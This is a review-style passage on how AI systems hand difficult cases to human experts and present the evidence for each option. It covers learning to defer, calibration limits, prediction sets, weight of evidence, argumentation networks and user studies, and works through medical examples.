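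A clinic could run the same test on dilemmas alone by pairing cases in which the same arguments clash. A positive result would show that the expert adds something to the program, though perhaps only by reading the same measurements more skilfully. The larger group of endometrial dilemmas has 28 records, enough for 14 pairs. That may be too few, since even 100 pairs in the emergency data gave a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

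In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for inputs that predictive algorithms cannot tell apart, and selectively use human judgment to distinguish them. In their experiments, algorithms often did better than people on average, but human judgment still improved the predictions on some cases, which the researchers could identify in advance. A group of dilemmas with the same pattern of arguments is a natural place to look for such cases.

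### Why confidence is not enough

Letting the more confident party decide would save a lot of record-keeping, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that rules of this kind come with no guarantee. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives calibrated probabilities. A party is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of cancer do have cancer.

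Here is an invented example with 100 patients:

| Machine's estimate of cancer | Expert's estimate of cancer | Patients | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The machine and the expert are both calibrated. The machine gives 50 patients an 80% chance of having cancer, and 40 of them have it. It gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them have it. The expert's figures are the same. If each answers "cancer" at 80% and "no cancer" at 40%, each is right for 70 of the 100 patients.

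When they disagree, one party is 80% sure that there is cancer, and the other is only 60% sure that there is none. If the team follows the more confident party, it wrongly diagnoses cancer in all 20 disputed patients. It is then right about 60 patients, fewer than either party alone.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse on some set of cases than the less accurate of the two. To prove this, Peng and colleagues find estimates at which the rule overrules each party, construct cases where overruling is a mistake, and combine those cases into one set. The theorem also covers Chow's rule, which hands a case to the expert whenever the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. So when the expert is fallible, Chow's rule is not guaranteed to do at least as well as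 the less accurate party.

The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, in which case the other can safely defer to it. A probability of 0.95 is not enough, because the party may be right less often than that in the cases where the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide every case, with the other overriding only obvious mistakes.

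The theorem shows that bad sets of cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the rule uses only the probabilities. Anyone with records of the patients in the table would notice that disagreement meant no cancer, and could use that fact to be right about 80 of them. Learning to defer also avoids the theorem's limit, because it learns from cases that record both the expert's answer and the outcome.

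People can also learn such patterns from experience if they see the machine's confidence and make every decision themselves. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that their expected losses while learning can grow with the number of combinations of human and machine confidence. Learning is easier when the two are aligned, which means that a rise in either estimate never goes with a lower true chance. The table violates this condition, since half the patients have cancer when both estimates are 40% and none do when one estimate rises to 80%.

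### Prediction sets

A classifier can also produce something that looks like a dilemma. A prediction set is a short list of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe the usual construction, known as conformal prediction:

1. Take a collection of cases with known answers, separate from the training data.
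2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the chosen rate, and round up. The score in that position is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible answer. List every answer for which this is no higher than the cut-off.

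Suppose there are nine cases with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80. For a rate of 80%, the cut-off is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.65, so the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.35. For a rate of 90%, the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.80, so the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

| New case | Set at 80% | Set at 90% |
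|---|---|---|
| Benign 0.95, malignant 0.05 | Benign | Benign |
| Benign 0.70, malignant 0.30 | Benign | Benign, malignant |
| Benign 0.55, malignant 0.45 | Benign, malignant | Benign, malignant |

If the new cases come from the same source as the nine, the set will contain the right answer at least as often as the chosen rate, averaged over all cases. For patients with an unusual form of the disease, the set could leave out the right answer much more often.

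A prediction set with several options is the statistical counterpart of a dilemma, but the options are included for different reasons. In the table, "malignant" joins the list for the second case when the clinic asks for 90% instead of 80%, though nothing about the patient has changed. Two colours of bean remain possible because no argument ranks one above the other. The bean program can give the expert its reasons for each colour, while a prediction set comes with no arguments to weigh. But a prediction set has a known error rate, whereas nothing guarantees that the small wrinkled bean is either black or green.

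In the design that Paat and Shen build on, the expert must choose from the set, so they can't give the right answer if the set leaves it out. Experiments can test whether people choose better from such a set. Paat and Shen instead study whom to ask when several experts are available. They favour experts whose first answer is already in the set and whose record suggests they are reliable on such answers. In simulations using real people's labels for images, this worked better than choosing experts at random.

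### Asking for a fact

Basic deferral gives a case to either the machine or the expert, even when each has half of the information needed to solve it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows what this loses with an abstract example, which is easy to put in medical terms. Suppose a patient has disease A, B, C or D, all equally likely. The machine has a scan that shows whether the disease is one of A and C or one of B and D. The doctor has the patient's history, which shows whether it is one of A and B or one of C and D. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better.

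In the proposed alternative, learning to ask, the doctor passes the history to a second model, which combines it with the scan and is right every time. The expert can also give other kinds of input, such as a test result, a written report or a statement of how sure they are.

Kakas and Michael's arrangement solves the same example by having the program pass its options to the doctor. A program with only the scan might be unable to decide between A and C, while the patient's history leaves the doctor with A and B. The doctor needs the program's list to see that the answer must be A. The list is enough here because the history rules out C. If the history only made A somewhat more likely, the doctor would also need to know how strong the program's case for C was.

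Pugnana and colleagues also work out how to spend a limited number of questions. The system should estimate how much the expert's input would reduce the expected error on each case, then ask where the reduction is largest. It should never ask where the input would make things worse. The same reasoning applies to handing over whole decisions. Suppose a program has 400 dilemmas in four equal groups, and the expert has time for 100:

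| Group | Machine's chance of error | Expert's chance of error | Mistakes avoided by handing over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 |

The expert should take group 2. A system that sent its most uncertain cases first would choose group 1 and avoid only 10 mistakes. Although the machine gets three quarters of group 4 right, that group should also go to the expert before group 1.

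If the program handles the other 300 cases by guessing the more common answer in each group, it is again forcing answers that its arguments don't support. Where the decision can wait, queuing these cases may be better.

### When the explanation is poor

A case may also deserve a person's attention because the machine can't explain its answer well. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) introduces REX, a system for classifiers whose explanations score each feature by its influence on the answer. People label a sample of explanations as good or poor. A second model then learns to predict those labels from the feature scores and two automatic measures, faithfulness (how well the explanation reflects what drives the answer) and stability (how far different explanations of the same answer agree). If the predicted quality is too low, the system withholds both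 the answer and the explanation, and a person can decide the case.

Across five data sets, REX separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.99. The classifier's confidence was less reliable. On a data set about sleep, its AUC was 0.24, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A system that hands cases to an expert only when its confidence is low would have kept many of the cases it explained badly.

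These results probably overstate how well REX performs. The researchers simulated the human judgments in this part of the study by comparing explanations with lists of relevant features. They also labelled the least faithful and least stable tenth of explanations as poor, and gave REX the faithfulness and stability measures as inputs. In another part, they tested REX on 1,050 explanations with five human ratings each, and report that it outperformed the other methods there too.

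A dilemma goes to the expert anyway, so this check would be more useful for deciding what to send with it. If gynaecologists rated the endometrial arguments as poor, for example, the program could send the image without them. If the program reaches a definite conclusion but explains it badly, withholding the conclusion could lead to a worse decision, because it may be right and the expert may be less accurate.

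### Experts who tire

An expert who outperforms the machine early in the day may not do so a few hours later. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine online workers in an image-labeling dataset who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

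Their remedy keeps the comparison between machine and expert but lets the expert's side vary over time. The system learns the usual course of the expert's accuracy during a session, and takes in whether the expert's recent answers were right. It hands over more cases when the expert is doing well and keeps more when the expert declines. Compared with a version that ignores time, it had the following results:

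| Task | Ignoring time | Following the expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels, worker 454 | 90.4% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Image labels, worker 54 | 93.9% correct | 94.8% correct |
| Chest X-rays, general cohort | AUC 0.792 | AUC 0.836 |
| Hate speech, steadily declining expert | 90.7% correct | 92.1% correct |

The experts in these tests were simulated, and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the decline so that differences between methods would be visible. A test using real answers supports the image results. Mou and colleagues replayed 200 answers from each of three workers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned time pattern. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so a hospital might get much of the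 benefit from a timetable that gives experts fewer cases late in a session.

Other recent work makes different assumptions about how experts change. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that accuracy depends on accumulated workload, improving at first as the person settles in and declining later. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows both the pool of experts and their reliability to change from one round to the next.

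A system that tracks an expert's recent record can measure the expert's performance only on the cases it hands over. If it stops handing over cases when the expert tires, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the record of mistakes to monitor the expert, and recommend using it only to decide when to hand over cases.

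## How can the case for each option be set out?

Gorgias would give the expert who takes over a case one explanation for each option, written as if that option had won. Evaluative AI instead gives evidence for and against every option and recommends none. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed it for difficult decisions in general, not only those where the machine faces a dilemma.

### Bluster and Prudence

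Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for anything else you suggest, but never recommends an option. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster.

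Most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) sums up as "recommend and defend". Miller objects that the defence only helps a user who is considering the machine's answer. Even a contrastive explanation of why A is better than B gives reasons for A and against B, so a user who suspects that B is right learns nothing in its favour. Miller argues that people then tend to fixate on the recommendation or dismiss it, and that they lose control over which options to examine. He also thinks the format suits experts badly, since they typically use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each.

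He illustrates the alternative with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The program starts with seven diagnoses, filters out the unlikely ones and highlights three. The doctor picks one, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the next diagnosis in the same way.

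The evidence against the favoured option may matter most. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Miller accepts that Bluster can be useful, for instance when time is short or little is at stake. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, which would be a problem for his own proposal. He replies that evidence about an option they are already considering fits what they would naturally do. That is a conjecture about users, and the extra reading could just as easily put them off.

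Miller's objection seems to apply even when a program is in a dilemma and can't recommend an answer, because two Gorgias explanations side by side are rather like two Blusters who disagree. A display closer to Prudence would list the reasons for and against each option, including those the program overrode as too weak. It would still be of limited help with choices such as the household's purchase because, as Miller concedes, evaluative AI does not help people work out what they value.

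### Weight of evidence

A list of reasons doesn't show how much each one counts. Weight of evidence is a way to measure this. The idea goes back to Peirce, from whom Kakas and Michael borrowed their beans, and the statistician I. J. Good developed it in the twentieth century. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. For an option h and a finding e, the weight is

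woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction compares how likely the finding is if the option is true with how likely it is if the option is false. A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference.

Suppose a patient has either flu or a cold, and the doctor notes a fever, aches and sneezing. The chances below are invented. The logarithms are to base 2, so each unit of weight doubles the odds.

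| Finding | Chance with flu | Chance with a cold | Ratio | Weight for flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | +2 |
| Aches | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | +1 |
| Sneezing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | −2 |
| Together | | | 2 | +1 |

The total of +1 means the findings double the odds of flu. If flu and colds are equally common, the chance of flu is now two in three. If colds are twice as common, the starting odds contribute −1, so the sum is 0 and the two illnesses are equally likely. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want displays to show the starting odds separately, because even experts tend to neglect them. Some of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed struggled with the concept, though most used the tool successfully.

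Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent within each illness. Suppose instead that in both illnesses, 70% of patients with a fever have aches, compared with 20% of those without one. These figures are consistent with the table. Once the doctor knows about the fever, the aches don't help tell the two illnesses apart, so their weight should be 0 and the total falls from +1 to 0. If colds are twice as common as flu, the chance of flu is then one in three rather than one in two.

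Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this double counting by weighing each finding in light of those before it. The total is then correct, but the individual weights depend on the order. If the fever comes first, it gets +2 and the aches get 0, whereas if the aches come first, each gets +1. An expert who asks how much the fever matters would therefore get a different answer depending on the order.

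*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) bases a version of evaluative AI on weight of evidence. Its implementation treats the findings as independent, though the method can work with other models. The expert can adjust how much each finding counts. For example, the model may give a high weight to dense hair in a skin image, but a dermatologist who knows the hair is irrelevant can in effect multiply that weight by zero. A display can make the numbers easier to read by using a seven-step scale by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour".

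With two options, anything in favour of one counts equally against the other, so separate lists of pros and cons would repeat the same points. With three or more, the lists can differ. A fever, for example, might support both flu and pneumonia and count only against a cold. When there are many options, comparing one disease with all the others together becomes uninformative. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest working in steps, for example by first explaining what rules out bacterial diseases and then comparing the viral ones.

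Showing the weights comes close to recommending an option, since anyone can add them up. When all the options start out equally likely, the one with the highest total is the model's own prediction. Le and colleagues hide that prediction from the user, who can still work it out from the weights. The weights also put every reason on one scale, which the bean program could not do for smallness and wrinkles. If reliable frequencies were available for both, the program could use them to justify giving one priority over the other, and might have no dilemma left to hand over.

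### Networks of arguments

Weight of evidence links each finding directly to an option. Medical reasoning often has more layers, with symptoms supporting a diagnosis and the diagnosis supporting a treatment. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose to represent such reasoning as a weighted network of arguments. The program would then rank the options as follows:

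1. Each piece of evidence and each option becomes an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1, which represents how plausible or important it is before anything else is considered.
2. Links show which arguments support or attack which others. Each link also has a weight between 0 and 1, for how much influence it carries.
3. A formula combines each argument's initial weight with the strengths of its supporters and attackers to give a final strength. In a layered network, the calculation can start with the symptoms and work upwards.
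4. The program ranks the options by final strength.

Yin and colleagues' illustration has symptoms such as a high fever and a cough at the bottom, diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and asthma in the middle, and three treatments at the top. They stress that the example is simplified and not clinically validated. Every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has the full weight of 1. Under one existing formula, anti-viral treatment and antibiotics each score 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. These scores are not probabilities. All three are below the starting value of 0.5, which suggests that the arguments against each treatment outweigh those in its favour.

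A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument, and the program will recalculate. For example, a doctor who distrusts a positive PCR test could lower its initial weight and see whether another option then ranks above anti-viral treatment.

The tie at 0.40 resembles a dilemma but may not be one, because a doctor might prescribe both drugs, and the ranking does not show whether choosing one excludes the other. Ties also break more easily than dilemmas. If black and green were tied for the small wrinkled bean, even a slight extra reason for black would put black ahead. In the bean program, an extra reason would not be enough unless it was also ranked above the argument from texture. Yin and colleagues require every pair of options to be either ranked or tied, which rules out options that the program cannot compare.

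They set out seven principles that a ranking should meet:

| Principle | What it requires | Do existing methods meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | New evidence for an option never lowers its rank. | Several do |
| Balance | Evidence for and against that cancels out leaves the ranking unchanged. | Several do |
| Equivalence | Options with the same evidence, equally weighted, rank equally. | Several do |
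| Dominance | If two options face equivalent evidence against them, the one with more or stronger support ranks no lower. | Several do |
| Robustness | Small changes in the evidence or weights do not cause large or counterintuitive reversals. | Unclear |
| Explainability | Users can see why one option ranks above another and how the whole order came about. | Promising |
| Contestability | Users can challenge the evidence, the weights and the ranking. | Promising |

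Robustness matters most for close calls, which are the cases an expert is likely to receive. Raising one initial weight from 0.50 to 0.51 could break the tie between the two drugs, and few doctors could justify choosing one of those numbers over the other. Yin and colleagues say that new ranking methods may be needed. In the meantime, a developer could vary the weights slightly, see which options swap ranks, and present those as tied.

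Because of the balance principle, a ranking, like a confidence score, may not show whether evidence is missing or conflicting. An option with no evidence keeps its initial weight, and so does one with ten equally strong reasons on each side. The expert would have to look at the network to tell them apart.

A ranking also puts one option first. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preferences, not a decision, but Miller had warned in 2023 that even showing probabilities might make people fixate on the most likely option. He suggested showing a set of likely options without saying which came first. The network could be used this way, with the arguments visible and the strengths hidden until the expert asks for them.

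The position paper by Yin and colleagues reports no trial. It also assumes that someone has already built the network correctly, a step they acknowledge is a major bottleneck in practice.

### Lists and dialogue

An expert can read a fixed list of pros and cons quickly, and a developer can check it for fairness before anyone uses it. But a list cannot respond if the expert rejects one of its reasons or does not understand a term. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, designed a set of rules for discussions among experts, who may be people or programs. The rules distinguish three requests:

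- Explain: I accept the claim, but I don't understand why it is true.
- Justify: I don't accept the claim, so give me a reason.
- Clarify: I don't understand a term you used.

In their invented example, a psychologist, a GP and an endocrinologist discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, constipation, weight gain, drowsiness and dry skin. The psychologist suggests depression and, when the GP asks why, says the symptoms are typical. The endocrinologist objects that the patient has no headache or back pain, which are common in depression, and suggests an underactive thyroid. When asked why, the endocrinologist points to the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The psychologist concedes that this may be right, and the three agree to order thyroid tests.

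A fixed list could have contained the same reasons, but the dialogue also includes the step from two competing diagnoses to a test that could distinguish them. It records who challenged what, which someone could consult later if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

But the answers can only be as good as the knowledge they are based on. When asked to justify one of its arguments, the endometrial program could only refer to its training images.

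*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a skin cancer prototype that lets the expert revise the case for each diagnosis. The program lists the visual signs it has found and proposes a prediction set of diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. The dermatologist can correct a sign, mark a suspicious region or add a diagnosis. If a correction makes melanoma plausible, the program adds it to the set. The dermatologist can also remove a piece of evidence or move it between the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

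That last feature is risky because an expert who favours a diagnosis of melanoma could move the contrary evidence across until the display supported that diagnosis. The prototype uses different colours for evidence the user has confirmed and evidence that comes from the program alone, but it would be safer to keep the program's original list in view as well. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists.

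An expert who only asks questions can also end up with a one-sided view by asking about just one option. To guard against this, Miller suggests a dialogue in which the expert names the evidence for their favoured option, and the program replies with the strongest evidence against it and points out any other options that the same evidence supports. For dilemmas, a sensible approach might be to start with a short list covering every option and then let the expert question the program in this way.

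### Which missing fact would settle it?

The three doctors found their deciding test by discussion. A program can also search for one. Daphne Odekerken, a researcher at Utrecht University and the Netherlands Police, describes how in a chapter of Castagna, Mumford and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022). Her method divides arguments and attacks into those that are certain and those that further investigation might add or rule out. It then works in a loop:

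1. Find the conclusion that the certain arguments support.
2. Check whether the conclusion is stable, meaning that it would stay the same however the uncertain items turned out. If so, it is final.
3. If it is not stable, find the uncertain items that are relevant, meaning that settling them could help to make it stable.
4. Ask a person to investigate one of those items, add the result and start again. The person can stop at any time.

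Suppose a program treats depression and an underactive thyroid as competing diagnoses for the doctors' patient from the earlier example. It has one argument for each and no priority between them. A third argument, for anaemia, has already failed because her blood count is normal. The result of a thyroid test is unknown, and so is whether her diet is rich in iron, which would be another argument against anaemia.

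| Thyroid test | Iron-rich diet | Possible conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | Yes or no | Depression, underactive thyroid |
| Normal | Yes or no | Depression |
| Low thyroid hormone | Yes or no | Underactive thyroid |

A normal result gives the program an unanswered argument against thyroid disease, and a low result gives it one against depression. The present dilemma is therefore not stable, and the test is relevant because either result removes it. The patient's diet is irrelevant because it only bears on a diagnosis that has already failed. (Formally, the two possible test results are separate uncertain arguments, and the test settles both of them.)

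Odekerken defines a fact as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of answers that would make a conclusion stable. This excludes facts that are merely interesting, but it can include facts that would settle nothing by themselves. For example, if a conclusion depends on two tests together, both are relevant.

The program can explain its request by describing two situations that differ only in the missing fact. Here it could show the doctor that a normal thyroid test would leave depression as the only possible diagnosis, while both diagnoses remain possible without the result. This adds information missing from the Gorgias explanations, which can mark an assumption as unconfirmed but don't show what would follow if it were false.

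Stability also indicates when more investigation is pointless, as in the household's dilemma, where the family already knows every fact that its policy mentions. But the program can only account for uncertainties that someone has listed, and an expert might know of a test that the program's authors never thought of.

Relevance also doesn't reflect how burdensome a test or question is, or how likely it is to settle the case. A painful biopsy and a quick question are equally relevant if either could settle the case, even if the question almost never does. The program would need to combine relevance with estimates like those of Pugnana and colleagues, who ask for help where it should reduce error most.

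The calculations can be slow. Twenty independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million combinations, and each additional uncertainty doubles that number. Odekerken and her colleagues proved that checking stability is hard even in a fairly simple system of rules and exceptions. She therefore also studies approximations, which run faster but can be wrong. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends the idea by examining which uncertainties to resolve to settle the status of a whole set of arguments instead of a single one.

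### Are these the system's own reasons?

If the displayed arguments do not accurately reflect the system's reasoning, a doctor could refute the argument for one diagnosis and think the dilemma is resolved, even though the real cause of the conflict remains.

Gorgias does well on faithfulness because it builds its explanations from the same rules that led to its conclusion. Yin and colleagues claim that explanations drawn from a network of arguments are faithful by definition, for the same reason. This is true of the step from the network to the ranking. But if a language model wrote the arguments, the network does not show why the model wrote those and left out others.

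Setting out the case for each option is harder with image classifiers because they don't start with arguments. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) replaced the last layer of such a classifier with weight of evidence. The program finds visual features in a picture of a skin lesion, then uses their weights to choose among seven diagnoses, so the weights shown on the screen are the ones that decide the classification.

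The features are less certain. In one version they have names, such as "irregular streaks", and the program learned each one from 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, taken from a different collection. If the program mistakes a hair for a streak, the display will give the correct weight to a streak that isn't there. In the other version, the program finds its own features and calls them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, and the doctor has to guess what they mean from example images.

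Le and colleagues also found that a faithful list can be short. With eight features, their program had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 81, against 80 for the original network, which used 2,048 features. With five features, the score fell to 73. The test set contained only 140 images and results varied considerably between runs, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Seven or eight reasons seem to be enough for this task, and a doctor can read that many.

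Some systems argue for an output without trying to show faithfully how it was reached. Shaheen and colleagues describe one by Prakken and Ratsma, a dialogue system that defends a classifier's output by citing similar past cases. Such arguments can still be useful to an expert with a dilemma, who needs good reasons for each option more than a record of the computation. The display should make clear whether it is giving reasons for an option or an account of how the machine reasoned.

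Reasons can also be faithful to a model and still be wrong, because the model itself can be mistaken. This happened in an exercise by Le and colleagues, in which people used weights of evidence to judge whether a house had a low, medium or high price. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and some counted strongly against "high". Everyone who saw this display chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

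### Order, number and length

Even when all the reasons are faithful, their order can favour one option. People tend to give extra weight to what they learn first, which psychologists call anchoring. Le and colleagues cite studies in which this happened more often when people saw a machine's recommendation before forming their own view. The option at the top of a page might benefit similarly, though those studies did not test it. Randomising the order for each case would at least prevent the same option from benefiting every time.

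The number of reasons is harder to control because it depends on how the author divides them. "Fever and aches" can be one reason or two. When Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices about house prices, one participant compared the amount of positive and negative evidence for two options, found it equal, and chose the one that seemed more balanced overall. Someone who reasons like this could change their mind if a designer split one item in two. Splitting can also affect the calculations. Under the monotonicity principle, extra support can never lower an option's rank, and with many formulas it will raise the option's strength even if it repeats existing support. Grouping related findings under one heading would help with both problems.

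An argument's length can mislead, because arguments that apply to fewer cases take longer to state. In the group of 14 endometrial dilemmas, the arguments for "benign" have four conditions and those for "malignant" have five. The extra condition makes the case for "malignant" look more thorough, but it only limits which images the argument applies to. A display could show a one-line reason for each option first, then the conditions for readers who want them.

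The display should treat the options alike in format and order, but it should not force every option to have the same number of reasons at the same length. Suppose one diagnosis is supported by a single decisive test and its rival by three vague symptoms. Adding two weak points to the first would make its case look worse, and cutting two symptoms from the second would hide evidence that the expert might need.

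## Do people decide better when they see evidence for every option?

Miller's preference for Prudence over Bluster rested on a prediction about how people would decide. Le and colleagues tested that prediction in what they believe was the first controlled comparison of evidence for every option with more common kinds of decision support. Participants who saw evidence for every option made somewhat better decisions, but they were members of the public guessing house prices. Researchers who study experts have mostly asked different questions, so the evidence on experts facing a machine's dilemmas is indirect.

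### Guessing house prices

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, dividing 100 points among the three to show how likely each one was. Everyone saw six facts about a house, including its age, its location and the quality of its construction. The rest of the display depended on the group:

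- Recommendation: the model's predicted price, with the weight of evidence for it.
- Explanation alone: the same weights, without the prediction they referred to.
- Every option: the weights for and against all three prices, without a prediction.

The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six. Few people would want to use a model this inaccurate, but it gave participants many chances to reject bad advice.

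| | Recommendation | Explanation alone | Every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The three groups took about the same time, so reading three sets of evidence did not measurably slow participants down. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a participant's confidence in their answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The group that saw evidence for every option had the best (lowest) score, by a small but statistically significant margin. Even so, all three groups' averages were worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by putting exactly 50 points on every answer,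 so participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The effect on reliance was larger. Compared with a recommendation, evidence for every option reduced agreement with the model's wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and with its right answers by about 7 points. That is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time, but may not be with a better model.

If half the people who reject a wrong prediction go on to choose the right price, a rough calculation shows that the display gains about 10 correct answers per 100 where the model is wrong and loses about 7 per 100 where it is right. It therefore increases the number of correct answers overall only if the model is right less than about 61% of the time. If everyone who rejects a wrong prediction finds the right price, the limit rises to about 76%. Both figures assume that people would treat a more accurate model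 in the same way. The accuracy of a program's best guess on a dilemma may well fall in or below this range. In the earlier clash of arguments, 14 of 20 past cases (70%) were benign, which lies between the two limits.

Half of the houses were close to dilemmas for the model. Le and colleagues measured its uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one price has all the probability and 0.69 when two prices share it equally, assuming natural logarithms. These houses all scored above 0.7. However, the table's averages also include the houses on which the model was confident, so they do not show whether the display helped more when the model was uncertain.

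In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to do the same task and explain each answer in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, participants who saw evidence for every option mentioned using the evidence more often than the other groups did. One of the two exceptions was a house with about equally strong evidence for "low" and "medium". Participants noticed that either price could be right, and some then relied on the facts about the house instead.

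Experts have good reason to fall back on the facts, because they may know something that the displayed evidence leaves out. Members of the public have only general knowledge of houses, so their answers on such a house are a poor guide to how well an expert would do.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar comparison by Ma and colleagues. They tested a recommendation against a balanced display of features for and against each possible answer, and against a display that challenged the user's preferred answer. Each design had advantages and drawbacks, and the recommendation was not always the most effective. The task was to classify texts, and Reicherts and colleagues warn that such a simple task may hide some of the complications of real decisions.

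### How much evidence to show

Evidence for every option can add up to a lot of evidence. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better with a selection. Its software helps security analysts decide whether each alert from a computer network is a real attack and, if so, what type. The software learns which information is useful by imitating the investigations of earlier analysts, who were simulated in this study.

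Thirteen people each classified 12 alerts, four with each of three versions of the display. One version showed all the available information, another showed only what ContextBuddy selected, and the third started with that selection but let participants change it. All three gave evidence for and against each type of attack and recommended none, so the experiment doesn't test whether showing every option is better than making a recommendation.

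Two of the four alerts in each set were easy. The other two were alerts that the model had got wrong with low confidence, which makes them the closest thing to dilemmas in the experiment. The published percentages translate into these counts:

| Display | Easy alerts correct | Hard alerts correct | Overall | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All information | 23 of 26 | 11 of 26 | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
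| ContextBuddy's selection | 26 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| Selection that users could change | 26 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

Participants gave 11 more correct answers with the fixed selection than with the full display. Seven of those came from one kind of hard alert, in which the model had mistaken harmless traffic for an attack. Seven of the 13 participants classified that alert correctly with the selection, and none did with the full display. Participants also did better than ContextBuddy alone, which got 75% of the alerts right.

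The time saved could matter to a busy service. An expert who decided 200 dilemmas at these participants' pace would need about ten and a half hours with the full display and about eight with the selection.

The poor results for the changeable display are harder to interpret. Participants always used it last, when they may have been tired. They also described it as two versions of ContextBuddy, one with all the information and one with the selection. When the two versions conflicted, participants rechecked the evidence, and some then followed the software while others trusted their own reading.

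Only one of the 13 participants had used an intrusion detection system before, so the shorter display may have helped mainly because novices couldn't tell which information mattered. It might deprive an experienced analyst of useful information.

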